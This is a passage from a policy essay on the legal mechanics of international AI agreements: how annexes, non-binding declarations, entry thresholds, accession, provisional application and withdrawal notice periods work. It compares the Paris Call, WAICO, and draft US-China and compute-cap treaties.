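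Drafters can also restrict what an annex may cover. The Montreal Protocol's members can quickly tighten controls on a listed chemical but must ratify controls on a new one. MIRI's drafts allow broader changes, since the director-general can alter both which research is forbidden and how large a training run may be. An international official could therefore make a scientist's project illegal overnight, and many countries would insist that only their own legislature can create such an offence. A quick procedure would be easier to defend if it covered only numerical limits and left new kinds of restriction to ratification.

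The treaty could also set a range for each number. Parliaments might approve a limit of 10²⁴ calculations and allow members to lower it to as little as 10²³ without further parliamentary approval. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability halved every year, that range would last a little over three years. Governments could begin work on a new range before the limit reached the bottom of the old one.

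## Starting with a small group and non-binding commitments

Every route described so far involves a treaty. Governments can instead start with a political commitment, which is a joint declaration or pledge that is not legally binding. A few governments agree on a text and sign it, usually without asking their parliaments, and others can sign later. A binding treaty may or may not follow after some years of working together.

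A non-binding declaration removes two of the four periods of delay, because no state has to ratify it and it has no entry threshold. It can also shorten the talks, since a government risks less by agreeing to something it can abandon. The imaginary state of Arvenia waited 35 months after its AI treaty was adopted for it to enter into force. Under a declaration, Arvenia could have started listing its data centres at once if it already had the power to collect the information. It could also have stopped a month later without breaking international law.

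American presidents can make non-binding political commitments alone, as they can some executive agreements, but Congress has asked to be informed of them. *Legislation enacted to increase the transparency of binding and nonbinding international agreements* describes a reform that created the first statutory rules for non-binding agreements.

### The Artemis Accords

The Artemis Accords are principles for exploring the Moon and other parts of space. Eight countries signed them on 13 October 2020: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates. Signatories promise, among other things, to be open about their plans, help astronauts in distress, share scientific data and avoid interfering with one another's activities.

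A country joins the Artemis Accords by sending its signature to the US government, which keeps the original text. Existing signatories do not vote on newcomers. Ukraine joined a month after the launch. There were 14 signatories by the end of 2021, 23 by the end of 2022, 33 by the end of 2023 and 52 by the end of 2024. Senegal became the 56th in July 2025.

The Moon Agreement, a 1979 UN treaty, took more than four years to get the five ratifications it needed and has never had more than 18 parties. India signed it in 1982 but did not ratify it, then signed the Artemis Accords in 2023. The difference is partly procedural, but the two texts also treat the Moon's resources differently. The Moon Agreement calls them the common heritage of mankind and foresees an international system for managing them, which countries with space industries disliked. The Accords support the view that countries and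 companies may extract them.

The Accords also had two advantages that a declaration on AI would lack. Many governments signed because they hoped to join the American Moon programme. And the basic law already existed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, so the Accords mostly had to fill in details. That treaty grew out of a non-binding declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1963, just over three years before the treaty opened for signature. But the two space powers of the time both supported the declaration and wanted the treaty.

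China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they announced plans for their own lunar research station and began recruiting partners for it. A small group can therefore grow quickly and still leave the main rivals in separate groups.

### What governments have promised on AI

The table lists the main initiatives as of early December 2026. All are non-binding or only planned, except the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and which is based on a treaty.

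| Initiative | Who has joined | How a newcomer joins | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | Informally, without ratifying anything | None |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies, four other groups | By signing | None |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Not settled | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | Not settled | November 2027 |
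| WAICO | 38 signatories | By ratifying after signature, or by applying to its Council | None; needs three ratifications |

The network of AI safety institutes is the oldest of these groups. Ten countries and the EU declared in Seoul in May 2024 that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the network held its first meeting in San Francisco six months later. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed to work on research, common ways of testing models and guidance on interpreting the results, and they have since run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then, Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

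Six months from declaration to first meeting is very fast, and the technical staff could start work without waiting for any parliament. But membership of the network gives an institute no power over developers, so it needs a national law to make a company hand over a model before release.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security asks for more. French president Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, some by video, on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the call, along with the heads of ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary also took part,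 according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but their governments were not among the six that signed.

The signatories promised to build on the network's work and create a common framework for assessing advanced models. Tests would cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over a model. Non-sensitive results would go into a public collection. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems, and to have ways of shutting those systems down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also promised better warnings of serious incidents, but agreed only to study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

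None of these commitments has a deadline. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave neither a timetable nor sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. A few deadlines would have been easy to add. For example, each government could have promised to name a contact for incident reports within 30 days, and each company to publish its first test results within six months, so that outsiders could at least see who was late.

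A larger group may only be able to agree on less specific commitments. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that 58 countries agreed on a statement about open and ethical AI at an earlier summit in February 2025, without the United States or Britain. The 2026 text makes more specific demands and started with about a tenth as many governments, though more may join because it remains open for signature.

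Companies signed the Paris Call themselves, which is its most unusual feature. Companies cannot normally join a treaty, and a government that joins must impose the duties on companies through national law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call even though the United States did not. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers stayed out. A company can also drop its promise when a competitor gets ahead, and no foreign government would have a legal claim against it.

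Britain hopes to bring in the largest powers through the G20, which includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken or block the compact.

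Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact will not be binding, so waiting for it before passing a British law could delay the only enforceable rules under consideration.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to include all countries. On 23 November 2026 he called on them to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That deadline would be very tight for a treaty, since the Council of Europe took 21 months to draft its own, but it is more realistic for a declaration. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, but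 Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that neither can produce binding rules.

### China's AI organisation

Other countries can join WAICO far more easily than the Council of Europe's convention. China proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam were among those that signed on 31 July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) counted 37 signatories in early August, and there were soon 38.

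According to Magliveras, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Any state can apply to join, and there are no stated criteria, but the Council, in which every member sits, must approve each application. If the Council cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, so no single member can block an applicant. Under the Council of Europe's convention, any party can. A country that does not want to join can ask to be an observer, and members can leave on a year's notice.

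The Council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision, which is less than half the membership. With only three members, two would make a quorum, and both would have to agree unless one abstained. Magliveras worries that an organisation this small would be global in name only, and that its future would be in doubt if few others ratified.

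The WAICO agreement was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November, less than four months after the signing, and China's foreign ministry said it was the first country to ratify. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary, according to Tatar-inform. The Russian site Klerk.ru says that both the agreement and Russia's decree took effect on 26 November. The date is more likely to be right only for the decree, because no third ratification seems to have followed. The organisation has started work anyway. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports on a first summit in Beijing, where Iranian officials suggested new departments.

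Like the early IAEA, WAICO offers help and asks for little. It works only on civilian AI, providing training, joint research and matching between countries that need AI services and suppliers. Members must pay contributions, but they do not have to limit any AI system or admit inspectors. Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist on AI policy, writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) that China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 states. Such offers help explain the quick signatures, since environmental treaties that provided assistance also attracted more members.

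No country from the G7 or the EU has signed, and India has kept its distance. Sytnik describes how countries could end up in two fixed blocs. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, and the United States has drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in the American group. If it carries out the threat, governments will have to choose between American chips and Chinese assistance before there is any agreement on risks.

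Opinions differ on how much WAICO will matter. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 expects China to use it to spread an approach to AI that leaves information under state control, while CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks it mostly gathers existing Chinese projects under a new name. She also thinks better testing within WAICO could reduce risks well beyond China, because many countries will use leading Chinese models, and some of these are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than Western ones.

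### Starting without the United States and China

Ten days before the signing in Shanghai, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would also start small. Chesterman, a lawyer, and Hall, a computer scientist, had both worked on the UN's AI advisory body.

They argue that AI is advancing faster than legislators and regulators can respond. National rules cannot solve the problem because models, companies and harms cross borders, and most countries lack the expertise to regulate advanced AI. Companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny. They conclude that governments need an agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help weaker regulators and give states a trusted place to exchange information about dangers, but would not license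 every model.

Chesterman and Hall want a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies to begin the work without waiting for a universal treaty. The coalition would gain legitimacy over time. The states they suggest include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf states. They accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but do not want either to delay the start.

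The article contrasts starting with a small coalition with waiting for unanimity, but few treaties require unanimity. The Chernobyl notification convention needed only three states to enter into force. A coalition saves time because its non-binding commitments don't need ratification. It can also include companies and research bodies from the first day, as the Paris Call does. If the agency is to have its own budget and legal rights, its members will probably need a treaty eventually.

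Chesterman and Hall praise the UN for giving every country a seat and criticise plans for a selective forum, yet the agency they propose would also start with selected members. Other governments resented the selective group of eight that sponsored the IAEA's first draft, and opening those talks added 14 months. A coalition on AI could limit such resentment by calling its first standards provisional and promising newcomers a vote on the next version.

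Bringing a small group's rules into a universal organisation can be harder than starting the group. In January 2019, some members of the World Trade Organization set out to agree on rules for electronic commerce. According to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they asked the full membership in February 2025, and again in December, to add the resulting rules to the organisation's agreements. That requires consensus, so one objector can stop it. If the AI coalition wants to bring its rules into the UN, it should decide early what happens when some UN members refuse.

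The AI policy writer Anton Leicht rejects the idea that middle powers should lead on international AI governance. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay apparently from early 2025, he writes that most international agreements without the United States "would be a farce". Most of the leading models are American, and the American government controls much of the supply of chips. He thinks that government wants little from other countries on AI and would distrust a Chinese-led process. Middle powers also know less about AI than the American and Chinese governments they hope to constrain, and their proposals may look like an attempt to catch up.

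Some of this is out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed the Paris Call, and an American treasury secretary attended the meeting. On 26 September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. But neither government has signed the Call, and the dialogue is not an agreement. Leicht is clearly right about limits on training. If Canada, France and Norway agreed to cap training runs, the companies best able to carry out large runs could still do so elsewhere.

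He is less convincing about testing and incident reports. A British or Singaporean institute can examine an American model already on sale in its country, and a French hospital attacked with AI can warn hospitals in Finland. American and Chinese help would improve this work, but it can proceed without them. Even the proposals that put the two powers first, such as MIRI's draft agreement, would need tested methods and trained inspectors, which a smaller group could prepare.

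Leicht also doubts that governments can agree in advance, because their views of AI will keep changing during the talks. He expects them to make narrow deals in a hurry after something goes wrong, and wants experts to have short proposals ready that governments can adopt separately. Chesterman and Hall want to act before a crisis. These positions are fairly compatible, because a non-binding text on AI incidents could help negotiators write a treaty quickly after a disaster, even if no government ratifies anything until then. Negotiators were able to write the convention on notification of nuclear accidents quickly after Chernobyl because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting them.

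### Whether binding treaties work any better

Many treaties don't achieve their aims, so starting with non-binding commitments may sacrifice less than it seems to. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 meta-analysis in PNAS by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, pooled results from the 82 higher-quality studies among 224 that measured treaties' effects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not, and some may have done harm.

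Hoffman summarises the work in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. Where treaties had an effect, it seemed to come through socialisation, as governments talked to one another, came to see certain conduct as normal, and adjusted. Studies of the longer-term legal effects of ratification found them to be much smaller, and studies of entry into force found no effect.

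This lends some support to starting without ratification. If agreements influence states mostly through meetings, shared standards and the wish to look respectable, a declaration can provide all three years earlier than a ratified treaty. The network of institutes is a good example, since staff from the institutes meet, test models together and take the methods home.

The support is limited, though, because the evidence comes from treaties. Officials may have taken the meetings seriously because a binding text was at stake, and a declaration might not have the same effect. Timing also makes a treaty's effect harder to measure. Britain, for example, usually changes its law before it ratifies, so a study that looked for a change after ratification would miss one that the coming legal duty had caused. Governments that already planned to act may also be the first to sign, which would make signing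 look more effective than it is.

The negative results also need careful interpretation. The 224 studies cover a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence and measure very different things. Trade between two countries is easier to count than wars that did not happen, so a security treaty may work better than such studies can show.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared the effects of complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement in treaties, and only enforcement made a measurable difference. They conclude that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without it. This counts against the Paris Call, which relies on disclosure and independent testing and has no penalties, and equally against a ratified treaty whose members only report to one another.

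Some advocates want to combine a voluntary start with penalties. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes national commitments that governments would update regularly, as they do on climate. She would add mandatory incident reporting, independent tests and political bodies able to punish countries that ignore their commitments. But the Paris climate agreement is a treaty that states had to ratify, and it has no such penalties. Governments would be much slower to accept Palacio's version, and they would probably need approval from their parliaments.

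Standards can sometimes be enforced without a treaty. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, with 16 original members and a set of non-binding recommendations. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. It publishes lists of those that fall short. National regulators and private banks then put pressure on those listed, with banks treating them as riskier customers, and many governments have changed their laws to get off the lists.

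A coalition on AI could copy this by writing common testing standards into national law. Developers would then have to meet them to sell in any member country, wherever they trained their models. Rich customers in Europe and Asia give such a group more leverage than Leicht acknowledges. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, also has the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But the Financial Action Task Force included the United States and its banks from the beginning. Without the United States, an AI coalition would have to be willing to give up the best American models if their developers refused to comply.

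## What proposed AI agreements say about joining and starting

A coalition without the United States and China can test models and share warnings, but it cannot limit what American and Chinese companies train. Most proposals for binding limits on training therefore start with those two countries. Three proposals are detailed enough to compare.

The longest proposed agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and put a council of the United States and China in charge. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains a shorter draft treaty with the same cap. Later papers also credit Akash Wasil with this draft. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty, which would let companies develop models above a certain size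 unless national AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. If they did, governments would have to make the companies pause. The conditional treaty exists only as a list of provisions.

| | US-China agreement (2025) | Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join first | The United States and China | Any two states | The United States and China |
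| Entry threshold | No clause | Two ratifications, then 60 days | Not covered |
| Provisional application | No clause | No clause | Not covered |
| Interim body | None, but voluntary cooperation comes first | None; members negotiate an agency later | None; existing institutes do the work |
| How latecomers join | No clause | By accession, binding after 30 days | Not covered |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | 6 months | Not covered |

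### What the gaps would mean

None of the 15 articles in the proposed US-China agreement covers signature, ratification, accession or entry into force. The earlier web draft, on the site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also omits them, and its drafters say they are not well versed in international law. Both texts are illustrations, and real negotiators would add the missing clauses. Without them, the default rules of the Vienna Convention would apply, which suit this agreement badly.

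By default, every state that negotiated a treaty must consent before it enters into force. That is harmless if only the United States and China negotiate, but if 60 governments did, any of them could stop the agreement from taking effect. Unless the negotiators agreed otherwise, a new state can accede only if every existing party accepts it. Scher and colleagues want worldwide membership, but under this rule any member of a 100-member agreement could veto a new one. The United States and China could fix this later, since they can amend the agreement by themselves.

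The deadlines would also need rewording. Members must register their large chip clusters and move them to declared sites within 120 days of the agreement entering into force. A state that joined three years later would already have missed this deadline. Drafters could instead count the 120 days from the date the agreement enters into force for each state.

A more serious problem is that the agreement lets people keep using models trained before it enters into force and limits only their further training. If a year passed between signature and entry into force, companies would have a strong reason to finish the biggest training runs they could before then. A government that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose, and this duty might require it to stop those runs, but lawyers could argue either way. The two governments could instead promise, on the day they sign, to allow no training run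 larger than the largest already completed.

The compute-cap treaty does have joining rules. Any state can sign, ratify or accede, and the treaty starts after two ratifications. At the 2 per cent yearly rate typical of environmental treaties, the second of 190 states would ratify after about six months on average. But those two states might have no AI companies. If the two had to be the United States and China, the average wait would be 75 years by the same formula. The typical rate is no guide to when a treaty that needs both countries would start, because it will start only if both governments badly want it.

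Joining Miotti's treaty would also be disruptive, because it bans possessing and using AI systems above the cap as well as developing them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ calculations by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times that many. A country that joined would have 30 days to make its companies, universities and ministries stop using all of these models while its neighbours continued to use them, so few governments would want to join first.

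The treaty also leaves its hardest negotiation until after it takes effect. Members must report large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities", but the treaty creates no such authority. Members promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency and letting outside investigators into their territory. Until those talks succeeded, each member would have to obey the cap without a reliable way to check that the others were doing the same.

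Scholefield and colleagues' proposal would avoid much of this delay by relying on institutes that already exist. The difficulty is that the institutes would have to trust one another's results, because each may be able to examine a model's inner workings only if a company in its own country developed it. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five organisations with similar roles. The United States would have to accept Chinese assessments of Chinese models, and vice versa. Countries without an institute could join by relying on a regional one instead of first building their own.

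Any of these proposals would need to treat Taiwan separately. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, so an ordinary accession clause, open only to states, would leave out its chip factories. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

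### Starting in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for the full agreement and describe a path towards it. They call the path hypothetical and give no dates.

First, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would promise, for example, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They would also start tracking chips and researching ways to verify limits. Second, they would open secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres. Each would warn the other before very large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only in the third step, while testing ways to check how chips are used, and the agreement itself would come in the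 fourth.

Other countries could take part from the second stage by voluntarily filling in the same reporting forms. They could start quickly because they wouldn't have to ratify anything. But either power could stop reporting whenever relations worsened, without breaking a legal duty. The web version advises against smaller first steps that let AI development continue, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

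If countries join slowly, those outside the agreement also have time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years. The median ratification in Mazzega's data on environmental treaties came about five years after adoption, so other countries would have to join more than twice as fast as that to be in the agreement in time.

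### Reasons to join, and to join soon

The main reward for joining the US-China agreement is access to AI chips. Its technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to everyone else. Selling chip-making machines, even to another member, would require the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider whether the buyer might later leave. A country that joined could therefore buy chips but might never get permission to make them.

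Non-members could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, as long as inspectors could see that nobody was using them for banned training. This weakens the incentive to join, because non-members could still get much of the benefit. Scher and colleagues mention that members could cut off remote access to both chips and AI models. That would strengthen the incentive, but it would also harm hospitals and small businesses that had no say in their government's decision.

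A MIRI post about countries outside the agreement proposes further rewards and penalties. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with costs and technical skills. Non-members would face import bans on their AI services, trade restrictions and, if necessary, sanctions. The import bans are partly meant to protect companies inside the coalition. Without them, companies that follow the rules might lose business to rivals that do not, and then lobby their governments against joining.

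Scholefield and colleagues describe a related scheme, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify that a country enforces common AI standards. To keep its certificate, the country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A government could qualify by passing and enforcing a national law, so in principle it could join without ratifying a treaty.

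Trade limits work only if the members make up a large share of the world market. Three small countries that refused to buy uncertified AI would mostly deprive themselves, while a ban by the United States and China would be very hard to ignore. Drafters could reduce this problem by having the limits start only once members account for, say, half of the market. Import bans could also break World Trade Organization rules, which generally require equal treatment of members' services but have an exception for security.

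Most of these incentives reward countries for joining eventually but offer no bonus for joining early. Costs also give countries a reason to wait. MIRI expects monitoring to be most expensive at the beginning, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work, and it wants the founding powers to carry most of that burden. In the US-China agreement, only council members fund the regular budget, so other countries could join for free. The web draft instead charges every member on a scale based on UN contributions.

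A deadline would give governments a reason to join quickly. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force. The IAEA let states that signed within 90 days become members simply by ratifying. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee chip sales to countries that joined in the first year and make later applicants wait for approval.

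Force is a much worse incentive to join. The US-China agreement would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb AI facilities in countries that are trying to build superintelligence, including non-members. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind a country that never joined. The Vienna Convention also makes a treaty void if a state accepted it under an unlawful threat of force. A government that joined to avoid airstrikes could later argue that it had never been bound.

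### Four months' notice or twelve

Governments will hesitate to join an agreement they cannot leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, compared with twelve months in the US-China agreement.

The argument is that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outside country that starts to catch up. In the imagined emergency, the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training runs, and an outside country that was far behind then obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Epoch AI's data, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site would take 12 months. A member that gave notice when construction began could therefore resume larger runs as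 the outside country's data centre opened.

This calculation assumes that members notice the construction at once. In general, the notice period can be no longer than

**construction time − time taken to notice**

if members want to restart no later than the outsider. If they took six weeks to notice a four-month project, they could afford only about 11 weeks' notice. If they took a month to notice a 12-month project, they could afford 11 months.

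The size of the limit matters even more. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run today. The US-China agreement sets a far lower limit, which a company could reach in about a week with 1,600 H100 chips in a building it already owned. With a limit that low, no realistic notice period would give members time to react, so they would have to stop the outsider from getting the chips.

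The 12 months in the US-China agreement have almost the opposite purpose, which is to protect the countries that stay. During that year, inspectors would supervise the departing country as it handed over or disabled its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. Leaving would not help a country win a race, because it would no longer have the equipment to compete. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that members cannot halt one another's AI development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. But if no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

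Four months' notice would be fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Among arms control treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, the American-Soviet START treaty required six, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years. A notice period can leave room for diplomacy. In 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision before the period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the old notice was left. An AI agreement should state that the notice period starts over if a country suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it.

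The shorter period would probably make ratification easier. American senators would find it hard to approve an agreement that made their country disable its AI industry before it could leave. Finke's agreement would also end after five years, with a possible two-year extension if members had not yet agreed when to relax the limits. But China would gain little from an American promise that could end in four months. A compromise would release a departing member from the training limit after four months but keep inspectors in its data centres for the full year. The other members could then see what it was training and decide how to respond.

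### An imagined timetable

The table illustrates how several devices from earlier sections would apply to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. It is not a forecast. On both routes, each country takes 12 months to approve the agreement, and the secretariat takes 12 months to hire and train inspectors. Months in the table are counted from signature.

| Step | Staged route | Ordinary route |
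|---|---|---|
| Both governments sign | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Reporting AI incidents becomes a duty | Month 0, provisionally | Month 12 |
| A secretariat starts hiring | Month 0, as an interim body | Month 12 |
| The two exchange lists of large data centres | Month 4, provisionally | Month 16 |
| Both ratify, and the training limit binds them | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Inspectors start checking the limit | Month 12 | Month 24 |
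| The agreement binds a third country | Month 13 | Month 31 |

On the staged route, the two governments apply the articles on incident reports and declarations provisionally from the day they sign. They exchange their first lists on the same day in month four, which matches the 120 days in the US-China agreement. Meanwhile, an interim secretariat trains inspectors and practises at data centres whose owners volunteer.

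In month 12 the two governments deposit their ratifications together, because neither will want to be bound first. Finke estimates that the leading American models are about seven months ahead of the leading Chinese ones. If the limit bound the United States a year before it bound China, the American lead could disappear.

The third country joins sooner because the text allows any state to accede once the agreement is in force. The country's parliament can start work as soon as the two powers sign, and the agreement binds the country 30 days after it deposits its instrument of accession, as under Miotti's treaty. On the ordinary route, the country waits until month 12 to ask for an invitation, gets one six months later and only then begins its own 12-month approval.

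The training limit starts no earlier on the staged route, but by the time it starts, each government has eight months of experience with the other's declarations, and trained inspectors are ready to check compliance. If either legislature rejected the agreement in month 11, the provisional duties would end, but each government would still know what was on the other's list of data centres.

Approval could take much longer than a year. The New START treaty of 2010 took ten months from signature to entry into force. START, signed in July 1991, took 40 months, partly because the Soviet Union broke up. At START's pace, the training limit would begin in month 40 on both routes. The data-centre lists would still arrive in month four on the staged route, compared with month 44 on the ordinary one. Both timelines leave out the negotiations, which for START lasted nine years with interruptions.

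Inspectors could not reach every site in month 12, so governments could begin with the largest, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Monitoring would start in the first ten days at sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips, and in the next 30 days at those with more than 10,000. This order suits a new inspectorate, but it gives the owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

### Political will and verification

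A sceptic could accept every clause in this timetable and still think that rules about signatures are beside the point, because the United States and China have not decided to limit AI, and if they did, neither could be sure that the other was complying.

The people who write these proposals largely agree that political will is lacking. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. The two governments have since announced a dialogue, but no limit on development. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Scholefield and colleagues expect that the public and governments may respond only after AI has caused concrete harm.

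Verification is difficult for physical reasons. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a site with 100,000 advanced chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Yet their proposed agreement covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Devices on the chips could eventually report what each chip is doing, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices that a state could not secretly defeat. Until then, inspectors would need constant physical access, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

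For now, even perfect final clauses in all three proposals would probably not lead any more governments to sign. The IAEA's founders also spent most of their time reaching agreement, and they were creating a much weaker organisation.

Political will can appear suddenly, as it did after Chernobyl, when governments turned existing guidelines into two treaties within months. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for such a moment. How much time this would save depends on what governments prepare. A ready-made text might save only a month or two, because diplomats can write clauses quickly. Twelve states drafted the IAEA's Statute in about seven weeks. Training inspectors could take a year, and developing secure devices for chips could take several. That work is the most useful to start early, because a summit held after an accident cannot shorten it.

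Much of what these proposals call for needs no treaty. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments map where AI chips are, fund trial inspections that use satellite images and public information, set up hotlines and plan for particular kinds of emergency. Scholefield and colleagues would require companies to report incidents and cloud providers to check who their customers are. Incident reports could also help create political will by informing governments of dangerous failures that companies might otherwise not disclose.

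Rules for joining an agreement matter because political will can appear and fade quickly. Many of the governments that rushed to sign the convention against financing terrorism in late 2001 were slow to ratify it. If governments could accept some binding duties within weeks of an AI accident, fewer of them would lose interest before joining. But they might adopt whatever text was ready, even if it didn't address the problem. A cap on training, for example, would do little about an attack that used an existing model. Preparing several short texts, on incident reports, inspections and training limits, would let governments choose the ones that fitted the accident.

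Preparations can also go out of date. The US-China agreement relies on stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will also have to control how people run it, which is more intrusive and harder to check. In August 2025 they thought existing models were probably not capable enough for this to matter. In November 2026 METR found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research, so this may already matter.
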